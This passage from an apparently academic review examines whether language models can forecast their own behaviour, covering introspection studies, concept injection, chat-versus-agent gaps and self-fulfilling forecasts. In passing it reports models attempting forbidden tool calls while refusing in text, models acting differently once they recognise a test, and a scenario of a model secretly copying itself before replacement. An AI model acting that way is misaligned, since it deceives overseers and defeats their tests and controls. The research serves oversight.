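In Binder and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general predictive ability cannot explain the result. This evidence covers only the behaviours they tested, and GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was just 0.8 points. The two small models tested in *Would this change your answer?* showed no self-advantage. The paper also notes that another group found a self-advantage on planted hints, where Binder and colleagues had not.

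The outsider might also have lacked useful evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have helped, but a different kind of evidence might have. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the measured behaviour of many other models is a stronger comparison than one outsider trained on a limited sample.

Simple classifiers with no access to a model's internal states can match some of its apparent self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers computed labels from Llama's internal activity as it read descriptions of moral and immoral actions. After seeing some labelled examples, Llama could predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like self-monitoring. But simple classifiers did as well or better using only the input words, before any layer had processed them. When the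 labels still came from internal activity but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

Even if an outsider has the same examples, a self-advantage might show only that a model resembles itself more than it resembles anything else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to Binder and colleagues and test it on 21 open models. For pairs of sentences or possible next words, they compared the probabilities a model assigned with its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. They then calculated how well model A's answers matched model B's probabilities, for every pair of models, and fitted a regression that amounts to

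$$\text{match}(A,B) = a + b\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + c\,\text{same}(A,B) + u,$$

where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would make $c$ positive. Similarity did predict the match, but there was no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

This shows that tests for a self-advantage need to control for similarity, but it is weaker evidence that models cannot predict themselves. The questions were about good English, so a model could know which sentence it was more likely to write and still correctly answer that the other was better. A control for similarity can also be too strict. An exact copy of a model would predict the model's behaviour as well as the model itself does, even if the model introspects. Some of the models tested differed only in their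 random starting point, and their probabilities were so similar that comparing them could hardly have revealed an advantage. Binder and colleagues' control was too loose, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. The best comparison would be with a closely related model that still behaves differently on a fair number of prompts.

### Reports of learned preferences

A model's forecast of its own behaviour may use information that outsiders lack without drawing on the internal state that drives the behaviour. Training might teach the model to act in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe itself accurately, with unconnected mechanisms producing the behaviour and the description.

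Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created preferences that no model could have read about. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing the models the weights. The models then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

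| Correlation of reported weights with those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New choosers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New choosers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models failed, which shows that common sense could not have produced the later reports. The models also improved on new choosers, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into them, so they had learned more than a list of correct answers. But correlations do not show that the reports were unbiased. Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test for introspection, and the accurate reports might be a side effect of training on the choices.

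Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared cause of choices and reports inside the open model Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 steps of training on choices, the model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had still received no training on reports. Accurate reports therefore emerged much later than the behaviour they described. By step 3,000, the model also stored the preferences in earlier layers, where the mechanisms that produce reports could perhaps use them.

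They then trained 32 pairs of models on new choosers, starting one of each pair from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. As a causal check, they switched on only the groups of weights that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups to recover a given share of the full effect.

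This is good evidence that, in this artificial setting, some accurate reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. It cannot establish whether this is true of a single model, because the two groups' similarity scores overlapped. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from an unrelated mechanism. Such a model could give perfectly rational forecasts as long as its reports matched its behaviour. If further training changed the behaviour, the reports might not change with it.

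### Injected concepts

Another way to show that a state causes a report is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this by concept injection. The method records a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it reads a request to talk about a word, then subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations in a conversation where the model was told that researchers might inject "thoughts" and was asked whether it detected one.

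At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Injection did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested detection.

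A related experiment comes closer to self-forecasting because it concerns what a model meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response. The model normally described the word as an accident, but it sometimes accepted the word as intended when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. This suggests the model has some access to what it was about to say. However, recognising an intended next word is very different from predicting how often the model would refuse a request or abandon a task.

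Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. The models could be naming the right concepts because injecting a concept makes them more likely to mention it. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at one setting where detection otherwise looked genuine, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of responses, although it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

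Singh and colleagues tested whether such reports are about the model's internal states. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added manipulation through the prompt as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. General sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better.

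Lindsey's method establishes that an internal state caused the report, and Singh and colleagues accept that it satisfies privileged access by design. They deny that it shows second-order representation, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. They make the same objection to Binder and colleagues' result, since a model can simulate its response and pick out a letter without representing the response as its own. Lindsey also acknowledges having no direct evidence of second-order representations.

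A model does not need to represent anything about itself to make rational forecasts of its behaviour. A mechanism that read one internal quantity and converted it into the correct probability of refusal would give rational forecasts, and it could draw on information that any outsider would need more effort to obtain. An overseer could use these forecasts even if the model had no self-representation.

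## Described situations and real ones

However a model arrives at a forecast, an overseer can use it only if it concerns the situation the model will actually face. Researchers often ask about one situation and observe another. Let $y_{\text{asked}}$ be the outcome in the situation that the question describes, and $y_{\text{seen}}$ the outcome that the researcher records. Then

$$y_{\text{seen}} - f = (y_{\text{asked}} - f) + (y_{\text{seen}} - y_{\text{asked}}).$$

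If the forecast is rational, the first term averages zero. The second term depends on how the two situations differ and can have any average. It counts against the model only if the question was explicitly about the real setting and the model had enough information to allow for the difference.

### Descriptions and agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that give a model a short description of a scenario, ask what it would do, and treat the answer as evidence of how safely it will behave in use. They are mainly concerned with agents, in which a model runs inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its memory. Inferring behaviour from answers requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour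 inside a scaffold. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the others that matter.

They doubt the first assumption because an agent gets different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. A questionnaire might tell a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. A real agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, file listings and one cheerful email that mentions the new version. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself. An agent can also combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful plan, while most questionnaires offer only a few answers to choose from. An agent also reacts to the results of its own actions, and its scaffold prompts it to plan.

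Evidence suggests that these differences matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields and found that models attempted forbidden tool calls while refusing in text. This happened 219 times under system prompts that stressed safety. In those cases, a model that predicted it would refuse would be right about its text but wrong about its actions, so the forecasting question has to specify which one counts.

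Such results show that behaviour changes between chat and agentic use, but a model's chat answers may still help predict its agentic behaviour. For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests in chat and 60% as an agent, and its chat answers could still identify the requests it was most likely to refuse as an agent. Recalibration would then correct the predicted refusal rate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

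They also consider treating the answers as self-forecasts, which requires the model to know how it would act and report this accurately. They compare models with people, who have had a lifetime to observe their own behaviour. Even so, psychologists trust an extraversion questionnaire only if high scorers also behave in extraverted ways. A language model's initial training text contains no record of its own behaviour, later training gives it little reason to learn to predict itself, and it remembers nothing between conversations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that models have shown some self-knowledge anyway, but think that forecasting an agent's behaviour is much harder.

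A short description fits many situations, so the rational forecast is the average outcome over all of them, including rare ones that go badly wrong. A researcher who builds one elaborate scenario for each description is therefore comparing a forecast of an average with a single, perhaps unusual, case. But vagueness probably explains only some of the weak results for self-forecasts. When Blandfort and Pawar let models read the exact test items, the correlation between forecasts and behaviour rose only from 0.04 to 0.24.

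### Tests and deployment

Even a full agentic test can differ from deployment. A few tests can show that a car is safe because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody can assume an agent will be this consistent, and that a few serious lapses can outweigh a long record of good conduct. Recent models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

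A good forecast can look bad if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would misuse a tool in 10% of real cases but never in a test it recognised. If it forecast 10% for real use, the test would make that forecast look ten percentage points too high. A forecast of 0% would pass the test but be wrong about real use.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking safety tests on "model organisms", models that researchers have trained to behave badly in a known way. A test that misses the bad behaviour is not measuring what it should. The same check would work for tests of self-forecasts, but it would not rule out that other models hide their behaviour when they recognise a test.

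### What stated preferences predict

Researchers also use stated preferences to predict behaviour. If a model prefers one charity to another, it might work harder when the first one benefits. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They used five unnamed frontier models and 72 entities to which a user might donate. Each model chose between the entities in all 2,556 possible pairs, which gave a ranking. The researchers then observed each model's behaviour in separate queries.

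| Behaviour | Rank correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing donation advice less often for preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the entity benefits | 0.64 and 0.55 for two models, −0.24 for one, not significant for two |

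The first result is strong but unsurprising, because advising a user where to donate is almost the same as answering the preference question. The refusals are a more interesting positive result, because nobody had told the models to treat the entities differently.

The effect on reading questions was very small. The model with the correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlation is high despite this because each entity's accuracy is an average over 9,427 questions, which leaves little noise.

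On agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities. They ran each combination of task and entity five times, using 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks. If success rates were near 50% and the runs were independent, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 percentage points on the general tasks and 10 on the cybersecurity tasks. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one on reading questions. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find an effect in an agentic task, where the time models persisted with work that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

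Nobody asked the models whether they would work harder for entities they preferred, so none of these results shows that a model forecast itself badly. A model can prefer one charity to another and correctly expect to answer reading questions equally well for both. A preference ranking also contains no predicted rates, so it cannot be tested for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

Preferences can also look different when a model has to act on them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from standard one-shot questions with those inferred from choices in strategic games. Models appeared more concerned about their partner's payoff and the environment in the questions than in the games.

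In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from Cartagena and Teixeira's), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the size of such gaps depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and the researchers inferred a second ranking from those choices. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

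Forcing a choice turns near-ties into apparent preferences, so the 0.2 figure probably understates how well Llama's clear preferences predict its choices. But the 0.7 figure covers only those clear preferences, and every model gave neutral answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem in self-forecasts, because a model that cannot predict its choice can answer 50%, and the researcher can keep that case in the analysis.

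The choices in this study were also answers to written dilemmas, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would count them as more questionnaire responses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) came closer to real behaviour by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose.

### Commitments under pressure

A general commitment, such as a promise to follow company policy, doesn't specify which situations it covers. Psychologists have a similar problem when they predict people's behaviour from broad personality traits, which rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. People's intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47.

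Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same contrast in 11 language models. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about the specific behaviour correlated at 0.67 with honesty about confidence and at 0.47 with sycophancy (giving way to other people's opinions). Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the correlation fell to 0.53 for honesty and −0.07 for sycophancy. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had clearly positive correlations.

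The models' answers about sycophancy correlated fairly well between the two set-ups (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour did not (−0.02), so having the questionnaire in the conversation had changed the situation. The correlations also compare each model with itself under 54 combinations of temperature, prompt and other settings, so a model that behaved identically in all of them could not score well, even if its answers were accurate.

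Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, provide a harder case for a forecasting test. They had three open models act as workplace assistants in 12 regulated fields. They began each run by asking the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then had it choose from listed options in a scenario and challenged its choice in a follow-up message. A judge model scored the initial commitment from 1 to 5.

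Every commitment in the 5,760 runs scored at least 4. In the main condition, GLM-5.3-Flash followed the policy after the challenge in 93.8% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and Gemma4-31B in 97.1%. If a strong commitment counts as a forecast of 100%, the forecast never varies, so we can estimate only the mean error and not a slope. The mean errors are −6.2, −5.5 and −2.9 percentage points respectively.

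Kang and colleagues report that all three gaps differ significantly from zero, but a single violation would refute a forecast of 100%. If the commitments are instead read as yes-or-no forecasts, they meet Manski's condition, because each model complied far more than half the time. The gaps are therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

The wording of the commitments is harder to defend. A score of 4 meant that exceptions would be rare, which fits these compliance rates well, while a 5 meant that the rules were non-negotiable under any pressure. The mean scores of 4.90 to 4.98 imply that at least 90% of the commitments scored 5. The mean scores rank the three models in the same order as their compliance rates, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

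The main problem for an overseer is that the model commits strongly in every run, so the commitment can't be used to predict which runs will end in a violation. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers to their question did not vary usefully, and they suggest asking about specific scenarios. Asking for the probability of compliance in each scenario, under each kind of pressure, might produce forecasts that vary enough to estimate a slope.

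### Forecasts and records that cannot be matched

In deployment, a developer may be unable to match forecasts with outcomes. They might have a model's forecasts for a sample of requests and, separately, anonymised records of what the model did for users. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021), in *Rationalizing rational expectations*, developed a test for surveys with the same problem. It checks whether the forecasts could be rational under at least one way of pairing them with the outcomes.

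Each outcome is a forecast plus an error, and a rational forecaster's errors average zero at every forecast level. Adding such errors leaves the mean unchanged and can only spread the values out. The outcomes must therefore be a mean-preserving spread of the forecasts, which requires

$$E[y] = E[f] \quad\text{and}\quad E[\max(0,\,c-y)] \ge E[\max(0,\,c-f)] \ \text{ for every number } c.$$

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some pairing would make the forecasts rational, so the data cannot refute rationality.

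Suppose a model forecasts 5 minutes for half its tasks and 25 for the rest, but half the recorded runs took 10 minutes and half took 20. Both averages are 15. At $c = 10$, the average shortfall below $c$ is 0 for the outcomes and 2.5 for the forecasts, so the test rejects rationality. The forecasts vary more than the outcomes, so no way of pairing the two would make the forecasts rational.

If the forecasts were 10 and 20 minutes and the outcomes 5 and 25, the test for unmatched data would not reject, even if every task with a forecast of 10 minutes took 25 and every task with a forecast of 20 took 5. The ordinary regression would detect this problem, so matched data are much better when they are available. The one advantage of the test for unmatched data is that it tolerates a moderate amount of random noise in the forecasts.

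Comparing the whole distributions can reveal errors that comparing averages would miss. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues applied the test to Americans' forecasts of their own earnings. The average forecast did not differ significantly from average earnings, but the full test rejected rationality at the 1% level.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the second condition holds whenever the averages of $y$ and $f$ are equal. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, the left side equals $c(1 - E[y])$. On the right, $\max(0, c-f)$ is at most $c(1-f)$, so its average is at most $c(1-E[f])$. Unmatched data on refusals can therefore show only whether a model predicts the right overall rate. A model that refused half of all requests would pass even if it forecast a 0% chance of refusal for each of those and 100% for each of the others.

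Grouping the data by topic makes the test stronger because it catches errors that cancel out across topics. If both the forecasts and the records include each request's topic, and the model could recognise the topic, the averages should match within every topic. If the records contain refusal rates from repeated runs of each request, the outcomes are no longer just 0 or 1, and the condition on their spread becomes useful again.

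The forecasts and the outcomes must still come from the same population of situations. If the forecasts cover a researcher's test requests and the outcomes come from ordinary users, who send fewer harmful requests, the average forecast will differ from the average outcome even for a perfectly rational forecaster.

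## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

The tests described so far assume that making a forecast doesn't change the outcome. But a model that answers "I will refuse" may be stating a decision, and if the answer stays in the conversation, the model may then act on it.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests of a certain kind. When someone asks it to predict whether it will refuse one, it decides on the spot, states its decision, and then acts on it. Its forecasts are never wrong, so the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In an encompassing regression, the self-forecast would get all the weight even against a forecast from an outsider who knew the exact 70% rate, because nobody could know the decision until the model had made it. The model could therefore pass both tests perfectly without knowing how often it refuses such requests. An overseer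 could still rely on its forecasts, but only in conversations where the model has made one.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers disagree about whether people can rationally assign probabilities to their own acts while deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that they cannot. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a similar view with an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers them a bet that pays $10 if they order red. The diner can buy the bet and order red, so the bet is worth any price up to $10. If the price a person will pay for a bet measures their probability, the diner must be certain of ordering red. White is then no longer a real possibility, so the diner has nothing left to decide.

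Levi claims only that such probabilities are useless for making the decision, not that they are contradictory. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz objects that a diner with any doubt about ordering red would be wary of paying $10 for a bet that can return at most $10. Levi replies that the diner controls both the purchase and the order, which leaves no room for doubt. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce objects to using the bet to measure belief. The bet gives the diner a new reason to order red, so its price may reflect what they would do after buying it rather than what they expected beforehand.

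Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that people who are deliberating have more evidence about their choice than onlookers do. They know their past choices and can notice a slight leaning one way. They may need time to work out which option is best, and may doubt that they will choose rationally. Someone weighing two job offers could reasonably think they are more likely to accept one after its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even before deciding. Liu and Price defend Levi's side on the grounds that people normally find out what they intend by considering what to do.

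Hájek's reply seems to fit language models better, because they often cannot tell what they will do without working through the task. The dispute also matters less for self-forecasts than it appears to, because Levi allows probabilities for acts that the forecaster does not control when making the forecast. A model that forecasts in one conversation cannot control what happens in another, so both Levi and Hájek would let it state a probability.

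### People who do what they predicted

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that predicting their own behaviour can change what people do. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes one of his experiments. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity, and 49% said yes. When the real request came later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

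An ordinary test of bias would compare the predicted 49% with the actual 31% and find an overestimate of 18 percentage points. But the prediction was 45 points above the rate among people who weren't asked to predict. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the prediction removes part of the error.

Later studies suggest that the effect is usually much smaller. On the eve of the 1984 American election, Greenwald and colleagues asked 32 registered students whether they would vote, and all said yes. About 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of students who were not asked, but the difference was barely significant because the experiment had only 60 students. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In a commentary on that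 review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) cite their own review of randomised trials of health behaviour, which found only 0.09, and two large trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, that found no effect.

These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in language models. A model without stored memories has no access to a prediction from an earlier conversation, but a prediction in the current conversation stays word for word in its input. In Kocielnik and colleagues' work on sycophancy, having the questionnaire in the conversation changed how the models behaved afterwards, which suggests that a prediction left in the input can affect later behaviour too.

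### The forecast that comes true

Let $R(f)$ be the rate at which a model refuses once a forecast $f$ is in view, and suppose

$$R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f.$$

A forecast of 20% leads to a refusal rate of 30%, and a forecast of 80% leads to a rate of 60%. Only a forecast of 40% comes true, because $f = 0.2 + 0.5f$ has only one solution, $f = 0.4$. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studies the same problem for prices. A published price forecast changes what suppliers expect, and so changes the price. The paper proves that a correct public forecast exists if $R$ is continuous and bounded. The same is true for refusal rates. Since they lie between 0 and 1, $R(f) - f$ cannot be negative at $f = 0$ or positive at $f = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some $f$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast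 is correct.

If $R$ does have jumps, there may be no correct forecast. A contrary model that complied whenever the forecast of refusal was 50% or more, and refused otherwise, would make every forecast wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader thesis that full information about a free agent and its situation is not always enough to predict its choice, even if the agent does not choose randomly. Economies can also lack a correct public forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

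If a model always does what is forecast, then $R(f) = f$ and every forecast comes true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds something similar in crowds. If people do whatever they expect others to do, and fully believe a public forecast, that forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible.

A forecast's effect on behaviour also complicates recalibration. If the forecasts in the example vary for reasons unrelated to the requests, the Mincer–Zarnowitz line is $R$ itself, with intercept 0.2 and slope 0.5. The forecasts look too extreme, and recalibration turns 80% into 60%. That correction is right if the overseer keeps it private and the model is still shown 80%. If the model is shown 60% instead, it refuses only 50% of the time. Showing it each new correction would lead to rates of 45%, 42.5% and so on, halving the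 distance to the fixed point of 40% at each step. Palacio-Vera notes that a forecaster would have to know $R$ to find the fixed point directly, and $R$ depends on how far people believe the forecast.

Rewarding accuracy would not lead the model to the fixed point either. The expected squared error of a forecast in view is

$$R(f)\,[1-R(f)] + [R(f)-f]^2 = 0.2 + 0.1f.$$

The expected squared error is 0.24 at the fixed point but only 0.20 at $f = 0$. A model that learned to minimise squared error would forecast 0% and then refuse 20% of the time. This forecast would be biased, but it would score better than the fixed point because it would make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

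### What a fresh context removes

Under the fresh-context protocol, the model can't see its forecast when it acts, so it can't adjust its behaviour to match. The model that announced its decisions would lose its perfect record. If it decided once in the forecasting conversation and again, independently, when the request arrived, the two decisions would match only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, and the regression slope would be zero.

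But separate conversations do not distinguish prediction from decision if the model always decides the same way. Hájek imagines a person with a twin who faces the same choice and will choose as they do. Two conversations with one model can be much like this. If the model refuses a certain request every time, it can decide what to do in the first conversation and report that as its forecast for the second. The forecast will be correct, which is what an overseer needs, but it shows only that the model decides consistently, not that it knows anything about its past behaviour.

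The protocol also cannot show what happens when forecasts stay in the model's context, as when a user asks an agent whether it can finish a task and then tells it to start. An agent that keeps notes may also bring an old forecast into a new conversation. Blandfort and Pawar state that their framework assumes asking about behaviour does not influence it. A researcher could test this assumption by running the same requests with no forecast in context, with the model's own forecast, and with randomly chosen forecasts. The random forecasts would give a direct estimate of $R$, because they do not depend on the model's information about the request.

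### Training on a record of past behaviour

Training a model to forecast its own behaviour can change that behaviour, even when there is no forecast in the model's context, because the same weights produce the forecasts and the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this when they fine-tuned four open models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. In each training example, the model was shown several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the model's measured rate of yes answers.

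For some questions, answering "yes" meant that the model would show the behaviour, and for others answering "no" did. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict how much more often they would affirm a behaviour when doing so required a "yes" than when it required a "no". They chose this gap because it differs between models much more than the overall rates do. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured gaps on 40 categories of question held out of training.

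| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but their behaviour also changed. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before the training, and give Llama as the main example. Their published correlations support this better for Qwen, whose forecasts correlate more strongly with its old behaviour than with its new behaviour. Llama's forecasts correlate more strongly with its new behaviour, but they could still be badly biased, because forecasts that stayed at the old levels would have been off by 27 points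 on average.

The improvement was also narrow. Self-reports about demographic bias became more accurate, but partly because training had made the models behave more like other models. Subtracting the improvement in forecasts based on other models' behaviour left a gain in correlation of between 0.07 and 0.29. Self-reports about exam accuracy and giving way to pushback did not consistently improve. When the models saw the exact test items for tool misuse, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72, while Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13.

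Training on single responses did not help with general tendencies either. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, with 30,000 examples that taught a model to predict properties of its next response. Llama's accuracy on new examples rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model may already represent its next response internally, so training only has to connect that information to the forecast. A rate over many situations is not represented in any single response, so training may only teach the model which rate goes with which kind of question. They did not examine the models' internal activity to test this.

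A researcher could search for a fixed point here too, by measuring the trained model's behaviour, training the original model again on the new record, and repeating until forecasts and behaviour agreed. Gemma nearly reached one in the single round that Blandfort and Pawar ran, but it had also changed little.

### Rewarding forecasts of success

Reinforcement learning can avoid outdated records by scoring forecasts against what the model does during training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated household chores. Training rewarded success and, in the simplest version, added $1-(c-y)^2$ at each step, where $c$ is the agent's stated chance of completing the task and $y$ is the outcome. Three other versions varied this reward.

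Across all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because the agent learned how rarely it succeeds. Its average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 5% of steps came from successful attempts, partly because failed attempts tend to last longer. Always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the version, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

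The agents got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, with first-step AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But training did not detectably improve their ability to tell, over the first three steps, which attempts at the same task would succeed. Even a rational forecaster would find this almost impossible at the first step, because every attempt begins from the same situation. Later steps offer more evidence, but the comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

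On a second set of text games, the paper does report better early forecasts for attempts at the same task. The gain may not come from rewarding accurate forecasts, because a control agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format did about as well.

Combining the two rewards could also weaken the agent's incentive to succeed. Ignoring smaller terms, the extra reward for success at a step with stated chance $c$ is

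$$[1 + 1-(1-c)^2] - [1-c^2] = 2c.$$

Without the forecasting reward, an agent would gain 1 by succeeding. With it, an agent that forecasts a 16% chance of success gains only 0.32 by succeeding, and one that forecasts 0% gains nothing. There is no sign that this weaker incentive harmed performance on the chores. The trained agents succeeded on 19% to 20% of attempts, compared with 20% before training and 19% for the format-only control.

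### Testing a trained forecaster

After training, researchers need to measure the behaviour again, since a comparison with the old record would reward a model for describing its former self. One useful test would regress the new behaviour on both the new forecasts and the old behaviour:

$$y_{\text{new}} = a + b_1 f + b_2\,y_{\text{old}} + u.$$

If the model repeats its old record with some noise, $b_1$ will be zero. A positive $b_1$ means that its forecasts contain information about how its behaviour has changed. The researchers should also compare the forecasts with the new average rate and with other models' behaviour, because training can make a model more predictable to everyone.

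The test should include tasks and kinds of behaviour absent from training. Blandfort and Pawar did this and found that the improvement transferred little. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* used new tasks but trained the agent separately for each environment, so it remains unknown whether an agent that learned to forecast its success at household chores could forecast its success at anything else.

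## What besides ignorance can make a test reject

A model that judges its own behaviour correctly can still fail a test of rationality if one of the test's other assumptions is false. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. The test also assumes that the model was trying to state an average, that its answer matched its belief, that it had the information the researcher thinks it had, and that its behaviour stayed the same throughout.

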